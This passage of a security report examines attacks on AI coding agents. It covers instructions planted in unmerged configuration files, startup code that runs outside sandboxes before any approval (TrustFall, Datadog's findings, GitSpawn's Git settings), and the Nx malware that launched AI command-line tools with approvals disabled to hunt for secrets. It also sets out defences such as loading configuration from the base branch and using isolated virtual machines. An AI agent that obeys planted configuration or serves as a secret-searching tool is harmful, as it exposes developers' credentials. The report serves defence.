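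It is less clear how often simulators make such mistakes. In the first version of the paper, AgentDojo missed 57 (71.2%) of the 80 attacks that the researchers counted as real successes. The revised version compares all three simulators on the 69 combinations of task and model that had a matching live result, and only 14 of these succeeded live. Because what counts as a real success changed so much between versions, the 71.2% is not a dependable estimate. The researchers also chose most of the tasks for their dependence on a live runner, so the simulators were bound to do badly. The explanation of why simulators fail is more convincing than any particular error rate.

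### How much five runs can show

An attack that fails in five out of five runs may still be dangerous. If an attack works one time in ten, it will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. An attacker who can open ten pull requests has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

The researchers express this uncertainty with 95% Wilson intervals, which give a range of success rates compatible with the result. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper end of the interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. This is 43.4% after five failures, and it would take 73 failures in a row to bring it below 5%. Five successes with no failures are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

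The study also tested only two attacks through configuration files on each model, so a third might succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Paraphrasing the attacks made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the paraphrases covered only the same two goals. The study does not cover self-hosted runners or other CI systems such as Jenkins.

The products have probably changed as well. The researchers reported the vulnerabilities to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing their attacks, and these companies may have fixed some since. New features can also create new routes for attack. The results are good evidence that several widely used agents gave an unmerged file too much authority, but they do not show how often the attacks would succeed against any product today.

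### Loading configuration from the trusted branch

A harness can avoid this attack by loading configuration only from the base branch, the branch the pull request would merge into, because outsiders cannot write to it. The model can still read a proposed CLAUDE.md as part of the change under review, but the harness does not present it as the owner's instructions.

Anthropic has adopted this approach for some files. In older versions of its action, a pull request could include a settings file that made Claude Code start the attacker's program. Version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring the .claude folder and .mcp.json from the base branch before Claude Code starts, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*. CLAUDE.md is not listed there, so maintainers should check how their version handles it.

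On July 17, 2026, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot's code review to read its instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes, instead of the base branch. It made the change so that developers could test new instructions before merging them. The update also added CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md to the files Copilot reads. Using the head branch is convenient for a team whose members trust each other, but on a public project it could let contributors write the instructions for reviewing their own code. The announcement mentions no exception for forks. The firewall around the reviewer does not prevent misleading reviews.

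Loading from the base branch has another drawback. If a pull request changes the project's build command and updates AGENTS.md to match, the agent will follow the old instructions and may report a false error. This probably matters less when the agent reviews code than when it has to build it. The general benefit of configuration files is also uncertain. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) cites one study that associated AGENTS.md with shorter running times and another in which unnecessary requirements in such files made agents less successful and raised their costs.

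A harness could keep most of the convenience by using the proposed configuration when the author has write access and the base branch's version otherwise. Colleagues could then test their changes without letting strangers instruct the reviewer. Someone who stole a colleague's account could still instruct it, but they could already change the repository in other ways.

Maintainers who restore the files themselves have to delete new ones as well as replace changed ones. Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md, so a pull request might add one in a folder where the base branch has none. The list of files to restore also grows as vendors add features. It is safer to start the harness in a directory that contains only the base branch and give the agent the proposed changes as text.

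The example library's rebuilt review workflow already does this, so a CLAUDE.md in a fork has no special authority there. But if the maintainers merged a malicious CLAUDE.md, every later run would load it as the maintainers' own guidance. They should examine changes to these files as carefully as changes to a workflow, without relying on the agent's review.

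## Coding agents on developer machines

The example library's maintainers may also run a coding agent on a laptop, perhaps to find out why a contributor's tests fail. No workflow file lists the credentials this agent can use. The agent runs under the developer's own user account, so its commands can usually open any file the developer can.

### What a local agent can reach

Ambient authority is power that a program has only because of where it runs. It comes mainly from the internal network and the machine's cloud role on a runner, but on a workstation it builds up over the years as the owner signs in to more services.

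| What the developer has | Where it usually is | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | A folder in the home directory | Push code and log in to servers |
| Cloud profiles | Settings files of the cloud's command-line tools | Anything the developer may do in that cloud account |
| Package tokens | The package manager's settings file | Publish new versions |
| Browser sessions | The browser's profile folder | Act as the developer on any site where they are signed in |
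| Other projects | Neighbouring folders, often with passwords in a settings file | Read an employer's or a client's code and log in to its databases |

A passphrase protects an SSH key file, but many developers run an SSH agent, a background program that keeps the key unlocked and signs in with it on request. Browsers encrypt their stored sessions, but malware running as the same user can often still get them. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that in a June 2026 demonstration by the security group 0DIN, an attacker who got a shell on a developer's machine had access to browser sessions, GitHub tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys.

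The first condition of the containment argument therefore holds by default for nearly every credential on the machine. A CI run receives a stored secret only if a maintainer includes it in the workflow, whereas on a laptop the developer has to take the secret away to keep code from reaching it. A maintainer's browser session is especially valuable to a thief because it may let them release a run that GitHub has held.

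### Prompts, command lists and sandboxes

Three controls limit what a local agent does with this access:

| Control | What makes the decision | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The developer | The text of the proposed command |
| Command allowlist | The harness | Whether that text matches a list |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel | Each file or connection that the running program tries to open |

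Meged's attacks on command filters showed that an approved command can do more than its text suggests. Once the command starts, only the sandbox still restricts it, and in Anthropic's product the sandbox also covers any programs the command starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes allowlists as insufficient because attackers commonly use an approved tool to call a restricted one.

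Approval prompts can also miss an attack when the proposed command looks harmless. In the 0DIN demonstration, the repository contained no visible malware. The agent hit an error and, while trying to fix it, ran an initialization step from the project's instructions. That step fetched the attacker's command from the internet, so a developer who read the proposed command would have seen only ordinary setup.

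NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, warns that frequent approval prompts also train developers to approve without looking. Vendors therefore offer to remember an answer, which has caused leaks without any attacker. When a developer chooses not to be asked again about a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files, across 1,994 GitHub repositories. Claude Code configures Git on the developer's machine to ignore the file, but that setting isn't copied with the project to another machine.

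### What the sandboxes restrict by default

Anthropic ships Claude Code with its sandbox off, and developers can turn it on in a session or in their settings. OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Limit on the agent's commands | Claude Code, once the sandbox is on | Codex, default settings for a project under version control |
|---|---|---|
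| Writing files | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Reading files | Almost the whole computer, including credential files | No stated limit, but users can deny chosen paths |
| Network | No site until the user or an automated check approves it | None, unless the user approves or enables it |
| Protected parts of the project | The harness's settings, the editor's settings, Git's configuration and hooks | Git's folder and the folders for Codex's own settings |
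| Windows without a Linux layer | Not supported, so commands run without a sandbox | Supported |

For Codex, the table describes the command-line program and the editor extension. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode instead.

Cursor's command-line agent has a sandbox option too, but researchers found a startup step that ignored it. GitHub's firewall for Copilot works only inside GitHub Actions, so it does not restrict Copilot's command-line program on a laptop.

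Write restrictions protect the machine more than the secrets stored on it. A sandboxed command cannot install a program that runs at startup, but under Claude Code's defaults it can read the developer's cloud keys. An attacker can then steal the keys by sending them through an approved site such as github.com. Anthropic's proxy normally checks only the hostname a program gives, so a program can sometimes name an approved site but connect to a different one behind the same hosting service.

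Turning the network off makes theft harder, but a command can still write a secret into a project file, and the developer may later push that file to GitHub. Turning the network on in Codex gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature and gives it a list of sites.

Developers can stop a coding agent's commands from reading credential files. Claude Code has one setting that blocks sandboxed commands from reading home folders outside the project, and another that denies access to individually listed files and variables. Anthropic provides no default list, so files that developers forget to list stay readable. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes rules that make a location such as the SSH folder unreadable, and profiles that let commands read only the project and the system files they need.

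Claude Code can also mask a credential. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts. As with the credential proxies used on runners, the drawback is that the proxy must decrypt the traffic. On a Mac, Claude Code cannot mask a credential file and instead blocks all access to it.

Some settings weaken the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and an earlier rule allowing that command can approve the retry without a prompt. Docker does not work in the sandbox, so developers who need it have to exempt it, and exempted commands run with the developer's full access. Administrators can turn off retries outside the sandbox and make Claude Code refuse to start without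 a sandbox. OpenAI has similar rules for its own staff's use of Codex, requiring the sandbox and approval for unfamiliar sites.

### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory:

- **Block connections to arbitrary sites.** This prevents an attacker from sending data out or opening a remote shell.
- **Block writes outside the project folder.** Otherwise, an injected command could change a shell startup file, which the developer's next terminal window would execute.
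- **Block writes to configuration files wherever they are.** Hooks (commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session) and tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so a command that can edit their settings can escape. The guidance says that not even a user's approval should let the agent change these files.

The two vendors' sandboxes come close to these controls for the commands the model runs. NVIDIA's further recommendations include blocking reads outside the project, sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, using a virtual machine so that a kernel fault does not expose the host, and giving the agent only the secrets it needs for its current task.

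NVIDIA's ranking makes sense for attacks in general, because blocking writes and network connections stops most ways of taking over a machine. For credential theft, blocking reads should also be mandatory. An agent that needs GitHub or a package registry is hard to stop from sending data out, but a key that its commands cannot read is safe even if data can get out. NVIDIA notes that exposed secrets remain a risk even when network controls are in place.

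The guidance also says that harnesses should never save an approval for a dangerous action, because an attacker can reuse it later. Claude Code's option to allow a site permanently does not follow this advice. Asking for approval every time seems to conflict with the warning about tired developers, since they would see more prompts. To keep prompts few, NVIDIA recommends letting the agent work freely inside the project and blocking access to the most sensitive files.

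### What trusting a project starts

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, most agents ask whether to trust it. In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published TrustFall, research on what happens after the developer agrees. It covers the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026). All four read project files that can define tool servers, the helper programs that connect an agent to a database or another service. Once the developer trusts the folder, the agent starts those programs with the developer's full permissions.

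The dialogs differ in how much they explain. Gemini's lists each helper by name, Cursor's mentions helpers in general terms, and Copilot's doesn't mention them. An older Claude Code dialog warned that the project could execute code and let the developer trust the folder without its helpers, an option Anthropic later removed. In all four products, pressing Enter selects yes.

CI runs show no dialog because nobody is there to answer it. Adversa AI showed that a pull request could use the same files to start a program on the runner and send out the runner's environment variables. Anthropic's action now restores the tool-server file from the base branch before Claude Code starts, which should close this route for projects that have updated.

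Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined code that runs after a developer trusts a project but before they type anything. Attackers have already used such code in the Contagious Interview campaign. Fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project.

Codex protects against one version of the attack. Even in a trusted project, it won't run a hook until the user has reviewed that hook's exact definition. Datadog therefore looked for ways to get the same result without a hook, and found one in each product:

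- **Codex:** A settings file in the project can define a tool server that runs on the developer's machine. Codex started it as soon as the trusted project opened, without the second review that hooks receive.
- **Claude Code:** A settings file in the project can change the list of folders where the system looks for programs. Claude Code calls Git at startup to learn about the repository. With the project's own folder first in the list, it ran the attacker's program in place of Git. That program could then call the real Git, so that everything appeared to work.

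Neither attack required a response from the model or approval of a command. The researchers doubt that blocking a list of dangerous settings would be enough, since any program can give its own meaning to an environment variable. They also doubt that reviewing a project by hand can prove it safe, because an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses. They advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

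Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found that Cursor's command-line agent ran a setup command from the repository when it created a separate working copy of the code. The command ran before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even if the developer had switched the sandbox on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt within three days of the July 2026 report. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because the victim must first clone or open a malicious repository. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. In August, the command still ran outside the sandbox.

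### GitSpawn

On September 1, 2026, Rosales published GitSpawn, a set of eight ways to run code through seven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Four of the eight still worked on the day of publication, according to the security vendor Grith. The flaw lies in how the agents use Git. *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) traces it to the routine checks each agent makes at startup.

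Git stores local settings in a hidden folder inside each project. Some of these settings name a command for Git to run during ordinary work, and GitSpawn used one that Git consults when it checks which files have changed. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker puts the setting in a project's local Git configuration.
2. The developer receives the project as files, for example in an archive or a synced folder.
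3. The developer opens the folder in an agent, and the harness calls Git to check the state of the project.
4. Git reads the setting and runs the attacker's command with the developer's rights.

Hyrax points out that this happens before the approval interface appears, so even a developer who checks every action cannot refuse it. The project's source files need not contain any malicious code.

The attack's main limitation is delivery, because a normal clone does not copy the local configuration. A developer who clones a malicious repository from GitHub isn't exposed to this version. Grith tested three setups with one version of Git. The attack worked on a standard installation and with a safeguard that Git's developers added in 2022. It failed when the program calling Git cleared the dangerous setting, which Grith says Claude Code now does on every call.

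Clearing one dangerous setting still leaves others that an attacker can use. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a related flaw in a desktop Git program for developers who work with AI assistants. The program neutralized several dangerous settings but missed one that a comment in its own code named. An attacker could use that setting to run a command when a developer viewed the changes in a file. The program's developers fixed the flaw on September 30. GitLab observes that each tool tends to block only the setting behind its own last incident. It has found the same kind of flaw in several other widely used agents, which it has not yet named.

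GitLab also describes a way around the delivery problem, in which a hijacked agent on the developer's machine could write the setting into an ordinary clone. The Claude Code and Codex sandboxes help here because they stop sandboxed commands from changing Git's local configuration. However, Claude Code's file-editing tool runs outside the sandbox and relies on permission rules instead.

Cursor on Windows had a flaw with a similar result. It looked for the Git program in several places, including the open project, so a project could supply its own. The security firm Mindgard reported the flaw in December 2025, and Cursor had not fixed it when The Hacker News (2026) covered it in July.

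### Why the sandbox misses startup code

Claude Code and Codex put a sandbox around the shell commands that the model requests. In Datadog's tests and in GitSpawn, the harness itself started a program before the model had requested anything. The harness ran that program outside the sandbox, so the kernel never restricted it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks, local tool servers and several other helpers run with the user's full access, and the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages also work outside the sandbox. A developer who blocks sandboxed commands from reading a key file therefore has to add a separate permission rule to block the file-reading tool.

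The remedy is to put the harness inside the boundary too. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, in a virtual machine or under its separate sandbox program. A malicious project can still run code at startup, but that code can reach only what the developer put inside the boundary. This works even if nobody knows in advance which setting the attacker will use.

### The Nx compromise

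On August 26, 2025, attackers published the malicious versions of Nx that later gave UNC6426 its initial access. The versions were available for just over five hours. JavaScript developers download Nx 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). StepSecurity calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to look for secrets.

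The attack began on a CI runner. BeyondMachines reports that the project added a vulnerable workflow on August 21, and that the attackers used a crafted pull request title to obtain the npm publishing token. They used that token to publish the malware, which ran when developers installed the package on their machines.

The malware checked whether the machine had Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that it ran them with options that switch off approval and a prompt to search the disk, and that the attackers rewrote the prompt during the attack. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* lists cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and private SSH keys among the targets. The malware then used stolen GitHub tokens to upload what it had found to new public repositories in the victims' accounts.

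The attackers wrote the main prompt themselves, so this was not prompt injection. The agents gave the malware a search tool that could follow a general description of a secret and didn't need an exact list of paths. The malware gained no additional rights, because it was already running as the developer and could have opened the same files.

The approval prompts could not stop the attack, because whoever starts an agent can turn them off. Sandboxing the agent's commands would not have contained the malware, which started outside the sandbox. Installing the package in a virtual machine without credentials would have kept the malware from stealing anything on the laptop, whether or not an agent was installed.

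### Five places to run an agent

The containment argument's four conditions show how these settings differ:

| Setting | The run is given the secret | The steered process can read it | It can leave | It is still useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted runner | Only the job token and the secrets in the workflow | Usually, unless a proxy holds them | To any server by default | The job token until the job ends, stored keys until someone revokes them |
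| Self-hosted runner | The same, plus the machine's cloud role and any files from earlier jobs | Usually | Depends on the owner's network rules | The same, and a cloud role can issue new credentials |
| Vendor-hosted agent | Only what the customer connects or configures | Not if the vendor removes it or keeps it behind a proxy; ordinary variables are readable | Depends on the product; Codex cloud is offline by default | Session credentials briefly, the customer's own keys until someone revokes them |
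| Local agent without a sandbox | Nearly everything in the developer's account | Yes | To any server | Often for months |
| Local agent with a sandbox | Nearly everything in the developer's account | Often, unless the developer denies reads | To approved sites, or anywhere from a program outside the sandbox | Often for months |

The local sandbox changes only the middle two conditions, and only for the commands it covers. A vendor-hosted agent starts out safer because the vendor's machine never had the developer's browser or SSH folder.

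When a coding agent runs on a workstation, a developer may be watching and can refuse a strange command, stop a session halfway or notice that the agent is reading files unrelated to the task. On a CI runner, nobody sees an attack until afterwards, and the run may have access to a publishing token.

A developer at the workstation can stop an attack only if they are looking at the right moment. Startup code runs before there is anything to approve, and a developer who lets the agent run every command without asking, as in the AIShellJack tests, loses most of the benefit of being present. The laptop also exposes many unrelated systems at once.

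The Nx case shows that the security of CI runners and developer machines depends on protecting both. Attackers stole a publishing token from a runner and used it to publish a package that stole secrets from laptops. One intruder then used a GitHub token from a developer's machine to enter that company's CI and then its cloud. For the example library, the laptop is now the weaker of the two, because the rebuilt review workflow no longer contains the publishing token or the cloud role, but a maintainer's laptop may hold equivalents of both.

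### Moving the agent off the laptop

Suppose the maintainer who publishes the library's releases has an SSH key for GitHub, an npm login, an administrator's profile for the cloud account, a browser signed in to GitHub and the source code of an employer's product. None of these is necessary for fixing a bug in the library. The maintainer therefore moves the agent to a separate virtual machine:

1. They create the machine with its own disk and user account, and share no folders with the laptop.
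2. They clone the library inside it. The repository is public, so this needs no GitHub credential.
3. They give the agent its own model key with a low spending limit.
4. They limit the machine's outbound connections, from outside the machine, to GitHub, the npm registry and the model provider.
5. The agent edits the code and runs the tests there.
6. The maintainer exports the changes as a patch, reads it on the laptop and pushes it to GitHub from there.

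If the agent now follows a hidden instruction, the commands it runs find only one credential, the model key. They can still send it out through GitHub or npm, a risk with any list of allowed sites, but the thief gets only a small budget that the maintainer can cut off. The first condition is false for everything that stayed on the laptop. The same is true if malicious code runs at startup, because the harness is also inside the machine.

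A lighter alternative is a development container, which has the project's tools installed and can be opened directly in editors such as Visual Studio Code. OpenAI publishes an example for Codex with a firewall, and warns that if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including the Codex login. The virtual machine is the better choice for projects from strangers because it has its own kernel. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for work that must not share data, so the employer's product should not go into the same virtual machine as those projects.

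Convenience features can give the agent back what the move took away:

| Connection to the laptop | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|
| The home folder | Every credential file in it |
| The SSH or cloud settings folder | The keys themselves |
| A project folder that both sides can write to | A way to plant Git settings, editor tasks or build scripts that the laptop later runs |
| A forwarded SSH agent | The ability to sign in with the laptop's key while the connection lasts, although the key never leaves the laptop |
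| A forwarded Git login helper | The GitHub token, which the helper hands to any program that asks for it |
| The Docker socket, through which programs control Docker | In effect, control of the laptop |
| A permanent folder for the agent's settings | A place where malicious settings can survive when the maintainer rebuilds the environment |

Some editors automatically forward the SSH agent and Git login when they open a container. The maintainer should check whether a push to GitHub works from inside the container, because if it does, the coding agent can push too. OpenAI's example container keeps Codex's configuration and the command history in permanent folders, so deleting the container doesn't delete everything the coding agent may have changed.

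The shared project folder is the easiest of these to overlook because it contains no credentials. Many development containers share it by default so that developers can keep using their usual editor. If an injected command changes Git's local configuration in that folder, the next Git command on the laptop may run the attacker's program with access to all the laptop's credentials. Transferring the changes as a patch avoids this because a patch contains only changes to the project's files, not the local configuration.

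The patch can still contain a malicious build script, so the maintainer should not run the tests on the laptop after applying it. The project's test workflow can run them on a hosted runner that has no secrets. The agent's machine will accumulate old code and forgotten logins if the maintainer keeps it for months. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding such machines on a schedule, for example every week. For this library, a rebuild means cloning the repository again and creating a new model key.
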